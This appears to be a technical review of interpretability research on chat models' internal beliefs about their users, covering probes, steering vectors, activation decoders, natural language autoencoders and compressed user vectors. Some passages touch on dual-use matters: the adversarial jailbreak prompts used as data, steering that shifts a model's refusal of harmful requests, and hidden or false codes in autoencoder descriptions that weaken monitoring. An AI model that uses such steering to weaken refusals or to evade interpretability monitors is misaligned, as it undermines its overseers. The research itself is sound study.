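| Llama-3-8B | race and age | age | +0.018 | −0.073 |

Removal did better than the instruction in the first four rows, and with Mistral the instruction led to slightly more films with a gender label. For Llama, though, the instruction worked better in four of the six cases, including the last two rows. Across all three models, removal significantly reduced the number of films with a gender label in only seven of 18 cases.

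Steering looks better on the study's other measure, the distance between the films' plot summaries, where it matched or beat the instruction in 16 of the 18 cases. But plots can change without becoming less stereotyped, and random pushes at α = 5 also changed them somewhat. The labels are therefore the better guide to whether stereotyping has decreased, at least for race and gender. A human who relabelled 90 of the films agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of race labels and 83% of gender labels, but only 63% of age labels.

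Removal reduced the models' general ability only slightly. Yan and colleagues gave each model 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points at α = 1 and 2.8 points at α = 5. The instruction to ignore demographics raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by ten points, which the researchers attribute to the added system prompt changing the format of Qwen's answers. If so, the instruction may have affected its film lists for the same reason, which makes the comparison for that model harder to interpret.

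### Changing one attribute without another

The Harvard intervention treated the attributes as independent. Yan and colleagues tested this assumption on conversations that contained cues for two attributes at once. With Mistral, removing the gender direction cut the share of films with a gender label by 0.169 and left the share with a racial label almost unchanged (+0.004). With Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction cut the share with a racial label by 0.130, but it also cut the share with an age label by 0.104. Only three of the seven significant reductions did not affect the other attribute.

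The cues combined more simply inside the network than in its answers. Yan and colleagues could reconstruct much of the ΔA for two attributes as a weighted sum of the ΔA for each. In Llama with cues for race and gender, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80, whereas simple addition would make both 1. With cues for both attributes, the recommended films changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes from each attribute's cues alone. The list holds only five films, so a film chosen because of one cue may displace a film that the other would have suggested.

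### Whether the direction represents the user

In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) say implicit personalization occurs when a model infers a user's background from cues in the prompt and then tailors its response. Yan and colleagues more cautiously trace an effect from the cue to the activations and then to the answer, without claiming that the model infers the user's identity. If a user mentions Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, and the model recommends films about Black families, it may just be continuing the subject.

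In an additional test, they calculated a second direction from conversations in which the user states their race outright, and used it to counter the effect of indirect cues. In Llama, when the conversation had cues for race and gender, the original race direction moved the films' plots 0.086 away from those that the racial cues alone would produce, on a scale where 0 means no change. The direction from explicit statements moved them by 0.056. With cues for race and age, the figures were 0.078 and 0.041.

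A direction learned from statements about the user thus partly counteracts cues that never mention the user's race. We would expect this if both kinds of evidence affect a shared representation of the user. It could also happen if the word "Black" and a mention of Kwanzaa both make the model more likely to name the same films, without any estimate of the user. Asking for films for somebody else, as with the book for the nephew, would help to separate these explanations.

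## Decoders that state the model's belief about the user in words

A linear probe answers one fixed question, such as whether the user is a woman, so researchers need new labelled conversations for each attribute they want to read. Choi and colleagues at the non-profit Transluce instead use a decoder, a second language model that receives the chat model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The decoder's training labels come from what the chat model's answers reveal about who it thinks the user is, rather than from facts about the user.

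### Why the true attribute is the wrong label

Suppose 50 women and 50 men talk to a chat model, and it answers all the men and 30 of the women as if they were men. Researchers usually score decoders against users' true gender. By that measure, a decoder that perfectly reads the model's belief would score only 70%, while one that reads the user's true gender would score 100%. A researcher who wanted to measure the model's belief and picked the decoder with the higher accuracy would pick the wrong one.

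Training on true labels can also make the probe worse at reading the model's belief. Each time the probe outputs "man" for one of those 30 women, the training procedure counts an error and adjusts the probe's weights. The probe therefore learns to use anything in the activations that separates these women from men, even if the chat model's later layers ignore it. It may then classify users' gender well but predict the model's next answer poorly.

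### How to measure a revealed belief

To find out what a model takes a user to be, Choi and colleagues add a follow-up question whose answer depends on the attribute and let the model answer it several times. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, then acts as a judge. It reads each answer and picks the value of the attribute that the answer assumed, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The judge's choice can depend on the order of the options, so the researchers repeat the question with the options shuffled. They record the probability that the judge gives to each option and take the average:

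p(a) = (1/Nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ(a)

Here N is the number of answers, m is the number of orderings, and qᵢⱼ(a) is the probability the judge assigns to the value a when it reads answer i with ordering j.

For example, suppose a user mentions commuting through Shibuya and asks where to renew a driving licence. The model's first answer names a renewal centre in Tokyo. Its second only advises the user to contact the local licensing office. With two orderings, the judge's probabilities might be:

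| | Japan | United States | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, first ordering | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| First answer, second ordering | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Second answer, first ordering | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Second answer, second ordering | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.395 |

The revealed belief is Japan, with a probability of 0.55. The vague second answer lowers this number a good deal. A model may write a vague answer because it is unsure about the user or because vague advice is good enough, so the number isn't quite the model's confidence that the user lives in Japan.

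The model's default assumptions about the user can also distort the result. If a user says they live in Chicago and the answer refers to an American licensing office, the model might have given the same answer without the remark about Chicago. Choi and colleagues therefore ask the same question without any information about the user and calculate a baseline probability. They keep an example for training only if the intended value has the highest probability and exceeds its baseline by more than 0.01. Because they sampled only two answers per question for the training data, a difference of that size could arise by chance, so the training set probably includes some examples in which the model ignored the information.

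### The training data

Choi and colleagues' training set, SynthSys, covers 80 user attributes, from gender to how often the user exercises, with 3 to 20 values each. Each example pairs a system prompt that reveals an attribute with a user question whose answer should depend on it. In one example, the system prompt describes someone "who fits in exercise a few times each month", and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

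The filter removed most of the examples, keeping 78,964 of 399,232 candidates (about 20%) for Llama 3.1 8B and 109,514 of 421,632 (about 26%) for Llama 3.1 70B. In the removed examples, the answers did not clearly reveal the user's attribute, or revealed it no more than they would have by default. A model can evidently receive a plain description of its user and still write an answer from which a judge can't recover the attribute.

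The decoder receives only the activations of the user's question, so it can't read the attribute directly from the system prompt's tokens. The researchers wrote the questions for an attribute as a whole, not for a particular value, so the user's own words don't give the attribute away as they do in the Harvard conversations. The calorie question, for example, doesn't reveal how often the user exercises. That information has to reach the question's tokens from the system prompt through attention, which could also carry over traces of the prompt's wording.

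The filter keeps an example only if the revealed belief matches the attribute in the system prompt, so the model is right about the user in every training example, at least according to the judge. The decoder could therefore learn to report either the truth about the user or the model's belief, and only conversations in which the two differ can show which it has learned.

Transluce has released the unfiltered prompts as *SynthSysPre*, so other researchers can repeat the filtering for a different chat model. It has also released four trained decoders.

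### How the decoder reads activations

The decoder follows LatentQA, a method for training a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The decoder starts as a copy of the chat model, on the assumption that a copy is well suited to interpreting the original's activations.

Suppose the user's message has 12 tokens. The researchers save the chat model's activations for those tokens as it processes the message. They then give the decoder 12 question marks followed by a question, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" As the decoder processes this input, they replace the activations of the question marks with the saved ones, so the decoder never receives the user's message as text.

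Training adjusts the decoder to increase

log p(r | q, h),

the log-probability of the correct response r, given the question q and the activations h. Two stronger models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the questions and responses. Some were open-ended, others multiple choice or yes/no. Choi and colleagues left six attributes out of the training data: gender, age group, religious affiliation, geographic region, employment status and marital status. If the decoder can answer questions about these, it has learned something more general than a list of attributes.

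They also compared two ways of passing the chat model's activations to the decoder. In the simpler design, the decoder's first layer receives the residual stream from one middle layer of the chat model (layer 15 for the 8B model). In the other, each decoder layer receives the activations from the matching layer of the chat model. The two designs read user attributes about equally well.

A decoder is much more powerful than a linear probe, so it might draw its own conclusion about the user instead of reading the model's belief. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) cites earlier work that partly reconstructed a model's input text from its activations. A decoder might do the same without being told to, then base its conclusion on the recovered text. Because the decoder began as a copy of the chat model, it would probably make the same stereotyped guesses, so its answer could match the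 chat model's belief even if it never read that belief from the activations.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) reduce the activations to a small set of learned concepts, and the decoder has to answer from those alone. They report that it still recovers user attributes. The decoder can reconstruct less of the text from a short list of concepts, although a concept such as "talk about pensions" could still come from the user's wording.

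### Reading beliefs in real conversations

The hardest test used real conversations from PRISM, where people give only faint clues about who they are, so the model's belief about them often differs from the truth.

Faint clues also make the belief harder to measure, because the follow-up question can affect the answer more than the clues do. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. They found only two prompts that worked, one asking for a "hypothetical but realistic" Wikipedia infobox (the panel of facts beside a biography) and the other for an obituary. Both worked only for gender and only with the 8B model. The researchers kept a conversation if the responses to both prompts indicated the same gender, even if it wasn't the user's.

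For every other attribute, and for the 70B model, they had to compare the decoder with the participants' own answers to the survey.

| Chat model | Correct answer | Decoder | Asking the chat model directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | User's true gender | 61% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gender revealed by the model's answers | 73% | lower than the decoder |
| Llama 3.1 70B | User's true gender | 47% | 26% (open question), 6% (multiple choice) |

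For the 8B model, the decoder's output matched the model's belief about the user's gender more often than it matched the user's actual gender. If both rates come from the same conversations, the output matched only the belief in at least 12% of them, so the model was wrong about the user's gender at least that often. A readout that recovered the user's actual gender would not produce this pattern.

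The decoder also predicted the model's belief better than a linear probe trained on the true gender of PRISM users, even though the probe had the advantage of training on PRISM conversations. This supports the case against training on true labels, but it doesn't show that decoders are better than probes in general, because the two differed in the activations they received as well as in their training labels. The probe received activations from only the last five tokens of the input, at one layer, while the decoder received them from the user's whole last message. A probe trained on revealed beliefs is a more informative comparison. Choi and colleagues trained one, but they stress the decoder's advantage over the probe trained on true labels.

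The 73% is also hard to judge without knowing how the model's beliefs were distributed. If the infoboxes and obituaries described 70% of users as men, a decoder that always answered "male" would score 70%. The sample also leaves out conversations in which the two prompts produced different answers, and those are probably the ones in which the model had no firm belief.

### Asking the model directly

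A decoder is worth using only if it does better than asking the chat model directly. Choi and colleagues asked the model open questions, such as "What gender do you think I am?", and multiple-choice versions, for which they compared the probabilities of the option letters.

Asking the model directly often worked well, especially with multiple-choice questions. When users' descriptions of themselves suggested their country, occupation or religion, the open question beat decoders that had not trained on the held-out attributes. Questions about gender worked less well. Choi and colleagues suggest that gender is more controversial for a chat model to guess aloud, and that the 8B model's training may not have taught it to refuse such questions consistently.

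The 70B model did much worse when asked about gender, scoring 26% on the open question and 6% on the multiple-choice one. The researchers see this as a sign that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. The multiple-choice method always takes the most likely option, so refusals alone can't explain the 6%. The model must have preferred an option that was rarely correct, perhaps "non-binary" as the least committal answer.

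The decoder's 47% is impressive only compared with these figures. Always guessing the largest gender group was right 49.8% of the time in the PRISM data that Neplenbroek and colleagues analysed. The result shows that the 70B model's stated guesses are misleading, but not that the decoder found a hidden, accurate estimate. The 47% also can't be compared with the 8B decoder's 61%, because the researchers could filter only the 8B model's conversations for a consistent belief.

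### Steering through the decoder

To test whether the information the decoder reads affects the chat model's answers, Choi and colleagues steered the chat model without using a fixed vector. Suppose the decoder reads a user as Swiss and the researchers want the chat model to treat the user as Lebanese. They write ten questions with answers that fit the new value, such as "What country does the assistant think the user lives in?" with the answer "Lebanon". Then they work out how a tiny change to each activation would affect the probability of those answers, and move all the activations in the direction that raises it:

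h ← h + η ∇ log p(target answer | question, h)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists those effects, and η is the step size. They took 20 steps, put the altered activations back into the chat model and recorded its answers. The tests used short descriptions of imaginary users, each followed by a request for an infobox.

In both designs, the decoder's reading changed to the target almost at once, but the chat model's answers changed to match only when the decoder used all layers. With the single-layer decoder, the chat model went on treating the user much as before.

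One possible reason is that when the researchers alter the user's message only at layer 15, the tokens after it can still get the original information through attention in earlier layers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a third design read the keys and values (the numbers that attention uses to pass information between tokens) at every layer, and it couldn't steer the answers either.

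Alternatively, the optimisation may exploit weaknesses in the decoder. It can adjust thousands of numbers, so it can find a change that makes the decoder output "Lebanon" without producing activations like those of a conversation with a Lebanese user. In that case the decoder fails on artificial activations even though it reads ordinary ones correctly.

A decoder that read users' attributes accurately could not always control the chat model well. Choi and colleagues also trained a decoder on LatentQA's original data, which didn't focus on users. It read the imaginary users' attributes almost perfectly but was significantly worse at steering the chat model. Filtering the training data for consistent beliefs improved reading somewhat but made almost no difference to control.

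Even the all-layer decoder tracked the effect of its own steering imperfectly, scoring well for gender but worse for the other attributes. The score multiplies the chat model's probabilities by the decoder's and averages the result over the 20 steps. It also falls when the chat model and decoder are equally unsure, so a low score can mean slow progress towards the target as well as disagreement.

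### Edits to neurons for France, India and South Korea

In the steering test, the change to be tracked came from the decoder itself, so Choi and colleagues ran another test in which the change came from elsewhere. They traced which neurons, the individual units in the network's layers, most influenced how the chat model filled in a user's country. They picked 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea by hand.

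In one message from this test, the user says they can't start the day without kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew. The researchers left the message unchanged but raised the activity of the "France" neurons while the chat model read it. The more they raised it, the more likely the chat model became to write "France" as the user's country. The answers of both the all-layer and single-layer decoders followed this change reasonably closely, though neither decoder had been trained on such edits.

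This is the best evidence that the decoder does more than reconstruct the user's words and guess from them. The words still suggested Korea, so a decoder using only those words would have answered "South Korea". The test also shows that the single-layer decoder can follow a change in the chat model's belief, as long as the change doesn't come from the decoder's own gradients.

However, the researchers chose the neurons because they made the model more likely to write a country's name in an infobox. Like the Harvard steering vectors, the neurons may respond to any mention of France rather than represent the user's country. A decoder that detected mentions of France would pass the test just as well.

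### Natural language autoencoders

Choi and colleagues' decoder needs examples with known answers, and a researcher has to think of the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs neither. They developed it at Anthropic and applied it to several Claude models.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives one activation vector, the residual stream of a single token at one layer, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. If h is the original vector and ĥ the reconstruction, training reduces the average squared distance between them:

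L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same vector and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a more accurate reconstruction. The reconstructor is trained at the same time on pairs of descriptions and vectors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

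where h̄ is the average activation vector. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The autoencoders in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The missing 20% to 40% matters for reading user models. A user's age might account for a very small part of the variation between activations, so the verbaliser would lose little reward by leaving it out. If a description doesn't mention the user's age, we therefore can't conclude that the network has no estimate of it.

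The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments without initial training on summaries, some verbalisers came to write garbled text while the FVE rose. To prevent this, the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text, asked it to summarise what a language model reading them must be "thinking about", and first trained both models on these summaries. A penalty then kept the verbaliser from moving too far from this starting point. The researchers acknowledge that Claude's guesses introduce unknown biases. About 95% of the training text for the Claude autoencoders was ordinary documents, with only a small share of conversations between users and an assistant.

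### What the descriptions recover about users

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions mention traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that can be inferred from the context. This was one of five tests that used inputs for which they could predict what the activations should contain, and graders checked whether the descriptions included that information. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, results improved as training raised the FVE, though some gains were small.

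A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all of these tests, so the researchers use them to compare autoencoders and track their progress in training. User models add another difficulty, because a trait that the context implies is closer to a true label than to a revealed belief. If a description correctly identifies the user as a nurse, we know the information was available, but not that Claude's advice depended on it.

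A bug in an early version of Opus 4.6 is more telling, because the model was wrong about the user and acted on the mistake. It sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user's first language to be Russian. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

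The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations, which switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions named the eventual language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The pattern made them suspect that some training examples paired a translated English prompt with an answer in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

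The count of language names is weaker evidence for a belief about the user than the descriptions suggest. "Russian" would also appear if the activations encoded only a plan to answer in Russian, with no estimate of who was asking. The faulty training data could have taught the model either the belief or the plan. The case does show that the descriptions can help researchers predict a surprising answer early and trace its cause.

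Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought to ask a question-answering decoder whether the user was Russian. If they had, the question itself might have prompted a plausible "yes". Their own question-answering decoders had this weakness. Rewording a question could shift scores by about ten percent in either direction, and the decoders sometimes gave confident but made-up answers. Choi and colleagues reduce the effect of wording by averaging over several wordings of the question and orders of the answer options.

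The same paper raises an objection to asking the chat model itself follow-up questions. A follow-up lets the model combine clues that it hadn't combined while writing its original answer. The objection applies to revealed beliefs too, since a model asked to write the user's obituary has to settle on a gender and may do so only then. A verbaliser that receives a single activation has less information for making such inferences.

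### Descriptions that work without being true

The verbalisers make false statements about the text at a substantial rate, and further training hardly changes this. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage doesn't mention. Statements about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and statements that recurred across the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. By this standard, "the user seems to have medical training" would deserve more trust than "the user is a paediatric nurse in Leeds", particularly if it came up repeatedly. But the researchers could check only statements about the text, so it is unknown whether the same patterns hold for statements about the model's beliefs.

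A more basic problem is that a description can help the reconstructor without being accurate. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the user is a pensioner" when the activations come from a conversation with a student, and "the user is a student" when they come from a conversation with a pensioner. The reconstructor can learn this reversed code and still recover the vectors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on the text's meaning rather than on odd word choices. However, these changes also preserve the meaning of false statements, so the tests would not detect the reversed code.

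*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, shows that this problem occurs in practice. It reports an experiment that varied the guesses used to prepare autoencoders for the model Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoders somewhat resisted irrelevant statements. But when the guesses were entirely implausible, the finished autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, while 99.3% of its statements were implausible. How believable the descriptions are therefore seems to depend heavily on the guesses Claude wrote at the start, and a high FVE doesn't guarantee that they are believable.

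*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes between identifying an activation and describing it. The paper cites an autoencoder developed independently by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. A description can evidently be distinctive enough to identify an activation and still omit or misstate a property that a linear probe can detect.

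Researchers can test a description by editing it. They change the relevant words, use the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and steer the model with the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a rhyme and for a model's information about which answers earn a reward. In the second case, changing "reward" to "penalty" made Opus 4.6 more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for, and worked better than a random vector. This would be surprising if the statement about rewards were an arbitrary code, because the edit relies on what the words mean. The equivalent test for a user model would be to replace "the user is Russian" with "the user is English", steer with the difference, and check the language of the answer.

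The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run it on every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe needs one weighted sum per token, which makes it much better suited to a display that updates while the user types.

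## A compact user vector trained on the model's own beliefs

Choi and colleagues trained a second language model to read a chat model's beliefs about its user. The single-layer version could read the beliefs but not change them. Holmov and colleagues instead use two matrices, in a method they call Belief Self-Distillation. One matrix compresses the activations at the end of a conversation into a user vector of 128 numbers, and the other writes the vector back into the model. They train both matrices on the same task so that they can use the same vector to read the model's beliefs and to steer it.

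### Training the two matrices

The training labels come from the model. For each conversation and attribute, the researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question about the user, such as "Which best describes this user's intent?", and record the probability it gives to each option letter. They use at least four versions of each question, varying the wording and the positions of the options, because models often favour a particular letter. They then average over the versions to get the belief b, a probability distribution over the values of the attribute.

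The researchers then run two frozen copies of the model, the teacher and the student. The teacher reads the conversation without a question, and the student reads a question without the conversation. The first matrix, A, compresses the teacher's activations:

v = A h(teacher)

Here h(teacher) is the list of 4,096 activations from one layer at the last token of the conversation, and A has 128 rows and 4,096 columns. Each of the 128 numbers in the user vector v is therefore a weighted sum of those activations, like the z of a linear probe.

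The second matrix, B, turns v back into 4,096 numbers, which the researchers add to the student's activations at the same layer:

h′(student) = h(student) + B v

The columns of B have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so Bv is as long as v. B therefore affects the direction of the push but not its strength.

The student now answers the question, which gives a second distribution, b̂. Training adjusts A and B to bring b̂ close to b by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

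L = average of Σₖ bₖ log(bₖ / b̂ₖ),

where k runs over the values of the attribute, and the average is over conversations and attributes. L is zero only if the two distributions are always identical. For example, if the belief about a user's income is 0.7 middle, 0.2 low and 0.1 high, and the student answers with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.7 log(1.4) + 0.2 log(0.67) + 0.1 log(0.5), or about 0.085. The two matrices together contain about a million numbers, roughly 0.01% of the size of the model.

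Without the vector, the student would give the same answer for every user, so whatever it gets right about a particular user must have come through the vector's 128 numbers. The teacher's activations also come from before any question is asked, which partly answers the objection that a follow-up question may cause a model to form a belief it didn't already have.

It doesn't answer it completely, because the student is a full language model and can draw its own conclusions. If v recorded only that the user had mentioned a pension and a mortgage, the student might infer the user's income from that when it reads the question. The vector has room for such clues, since it has 128 numbers and 31 would in principle be enough to specify all the distributions the researchers ask about.

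### The conversations and the labels

The data consist of about 58,000 texts. About 27,000 are conversations between real users and chatbots from WildChat. The other 31,000 or so are adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, which the researchers added because users with hostile or malicious aims are rare in ordinary chat. They used 50,000 texts for training, 1,000 for validation and 7,000 for testing, and trained separate matrices for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

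Five of the 13 attributes are gender, continent, education, income and political orientation; age is not included. The other eight concern how the user thinks and interacts with the chatbot: intent (benign or adversarial), trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors, style of interaction, complexity of reasoning, interest in the truth, emotional state and preferred kind of evidence.

The method depends on the model's multiple-choice answers reflecting its beliefs. Choi and colleagues found such answers unreliable for gender in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Holmov and colleagues checked their models' answers in several ways. The models rarely failed to choose an option, although Llama failed to choose one for 14.4% of texts when the question was about politics. Averaged over the attributes, answers to different versions of a question matched the most common answer 72% to 78% of the time.

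That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers would often agree too. If an attribute has two values and a model answers four versions of the question at random, the most common answer will make up about 69% of the answers on average. Over all 13 attributes, random answers would give an agreement of about 58%. The models clearly do better than that, but the labels for some attributes may be very noisy. The question about intent is the exception, with an agreement of 92% to 95%.

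Averaging over versions also can't remove a bias they all share. Llama's most likely answer was "university" for 94% of the texts. It may believe that nearly all its users went to university, or it may just be biased toward that answer when it has to choose between "school" and "university".

### Reading and steering compared

To read the vector, Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes on v to predict the model's most likely answer for each attribute. They trained other probes on the full 4,096 activations for comparison. To steer, they took the difference between the average v for two values, scaled it to length 1 and added it through B:

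h′ = h + αBΔv

The flip rate is the share of answers about the user that change to the target value. The researchers calculated it for 86 pairs of values, with 50 texts for each pair.

| Model | Reading (macro F1): user vector | Full activations | Random | Steering (flip rate): user vector | Full activations | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
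| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Compressing the activations h into the user vector v = Ah lowers reading accuracy by three or four points. Compression could hardly have raised accuracy, because a probe with weights w on the user vector computes w·v = w·(Ah) = (Aᵀw)·h, which a linear probe on the original activations could also compute.

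The comparison with random vectors shows that v contains information about the model's answers, but not that it contains more than the text's wording does. Garg recommends reporting a series of increasingly strong baselines when there is no single obvious one. Here the weakest could use only whether a text came from WildChat or WildJailbreak, which might be enough to predict the answers about intent and hostility fairly well. A stronger baseline could use the words in the text.

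The gain in steering is much larger than the loss in reading, at least for Llama. The user vector flipped 78% of Llama's answers, six times the rate for random pushes. Qwen's answers are evidently easy to disturb, since random pushes flipped 27% of them, and the user vector flipped 51%, about twice that rate.

Flip rates also depend on how firm the model's beliefs were before steering. The researchers kept a text if the model's first choice was at least 0.05 more probable than its second. If a model gives 0.45 to middle income and 0.40 to low, a small change can reverse the order. Steering with the user vector changed the probabilities slightly more in Qwen (0.34 on average) than in Llama (0.31), though far fewer of Qwen's answers flipped.

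Some attributes were much easier to steer than others. Trust in AI and tolerance of AI errors flipped 86% to 100% of the time in all three models. Continent flipped 75% of the time in Llama, 32% in OLMo and 18% in Qwen. The number of options may be part of the reason. If an attribute has two values, any change is a flip to the target, but a user the model believes is European could move to any of five other continents.

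### Changes in other attributes

When Holmov and colleagues steered one attribute in Llama, the answers about the other 12 changed 37% of the time on average, or between four and five answers per steered attribute. For example, making the model treat a user as a woman may also change its beliefs about her income or politics.

Not all of this is a fault in the method, since a model that learns its user is rich has some reason to raise its estimate of their education. But the 37% doesn't distinguish changes that follow from the model's own associations from changes caused by overlap between directions. Overlap must account for some of it, because the directions for four of the attributes, including intent and trust in AI, nearly coincide. Yan and colleagues had the same difficulty when they removed directions for race and gender.

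The researchers report the 37% figure only for the user vector. Steering with the full activations flips fewer of the intended answers, but it may also disturb fewer of the others, so we can't tell which method is more selective.

### Why the user vector steers better

One possible explanation for the gap between 78% and 21% is that the steering with full activations used a poor direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied how much the choice of direction matters. They didn't look at user attributes but at truthfulness and sentiment, in three models from different families. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept, and let Σ describe how widely the activations vary within each group. They compared directions of the form

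w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number they can choose. If λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w is simply the difference of the averages. A smaller λ gives less weight to dimensions in which texts of the same group differ a lot, as an accurate probe does.

Any push disturbs the model in general ways, so Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at equal side effects, measured by how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences. In all three models and for both concepts, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of the averages than the best direction for reading was. For truthfulness, the best reading direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of the averages.

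Holmov and colleagues used the difference of the averages when they steered with the full activations, so their comparison is fair in that respect. Other values of λ would probably not close the gap. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, an intermediate direction had at most 27% to 56% more effect than the plain difference, and that was only for sentiment. The gain shrank or vanished when the texts used for reading and steering matched.

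The more likely explanation is the training of B. When Holmov and colleagues kept v and the target direction but replaced B with a random matrix of the same kind, the trained B did better for 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo. Training evidently gave B directions to which the later layers respond strongly.

The flip rate is a rather generous test of the user vector, because training adjusted B until the added vector changed the student's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the flip rate measures changes in answers to the same kind of question. Steering with the full activations had no such training. A large advantage for the user vector shows that the training worked, but the advantage may not carry over to advice about holidays or clothes.

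Like other steering vectors, Bv might make particular words more likely instead of changing a belief. The options rotate, so the vector can't succeed by favouring the letter B, but it could succeed by favouring the word "female". A multiple-choice question about the gender of the user's doctor would be a simple check for this.

Holmov and colleagues mostly use examples to show how steering affects ordinary answers, such as changing the main character of a story or the recommended film. The only behaviour they measured on a larger scale was the refusal of harmful requests, which changed with the model's estimate of the user's intent. Choi and colleagues' follow-up questions would be a good way to extend the test to the other attributes.

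The results also depend on the strength of the steering. For each pair of values, the researchers chose the α that flipped the most answers while leaving no more than 15% unreadable. In Llama, they tried strengths up to 1.9 times the average length of the activations. They applied the same rule to all three methods, so the ranking is probably sound. But the percentages are the best each method could do, and nobody has compared the three at equal side effects, which is the kind of comparison Sadeghi and Becker made.

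### From explicit statements to natural conversations

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on explicit statements can read the beliefs a model forms in ordinary conversation. They wrote four statements for each value of each attribute and added them to the start of 100 everyday tasks. In one example, the user says "Hi! I don't have much money" and then asks why people have to file tax returns. They trained one set of probes on the resulting texts, about 15,000 in all, and compared it with probes trained on the models' beliefs about the users in the main data.

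| Model | Trained on statements, tested on statements | Trained on statements, tested on natural conversations | Trained on natural conversations, tested on statements | Trained and tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The scores are macro F1, and guessing would give about 0.34, so probes trained on explicit statements do little better than guessing on the natural conversations. The AUC also fell, from about 1.00 to between 0.65 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a text with a given value above one without it. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so a badly placed threshold doesn't explain the drop.

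Holmov and colleagues conclude that explicit cues can produce representations quite unlike those that arise in natural conversation, but the table better supports a weaker conclusion. In Llama, the probes trained on natural conversations read explicit statements slightly better than they read natural conversations, so the two kinds of text must have something in common. The probes trained on statements may have failed to learn it because recognising the wording of the statements was easier. The researchers held out some tasks for testing but not the statements, so a probe could score 0.99 by recognising four sentences for each value.

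The labels also differ. For the statements, the correct answer is what the user said, while for the natural conversations it is the model's multiple-choice answer, which can be noisy, so some of the drop would occur even with a perfect probe for stated attributes. The term "natural" also overstates how ordinary the data is, since more than half the texts are adversarial prompts.

The experiment is meant to represent the probes in *Reading Between the Prompts*, but it omits their "no information" option, so the new probes must always choose one of the values. The result is a good reason to distrust probes trained on a few fixed sentences, but it is weaker evidence against the earlier findings.

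### The default user

The user vectors for different conversations are very similar. Their average cosine similarity is between 0.89 and 0.92, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, so about 80% of a typical vector's squared length lies along a direction that all users share, and only the remaining 20% or so distinguishes one user from another.

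Holmov and colleagues interpret the average vector as the model's default user and apply their probes to it. In all three models, the probes classify this user as a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and benign intentions. Only the classification of intentions had high confidence, at 0.98.

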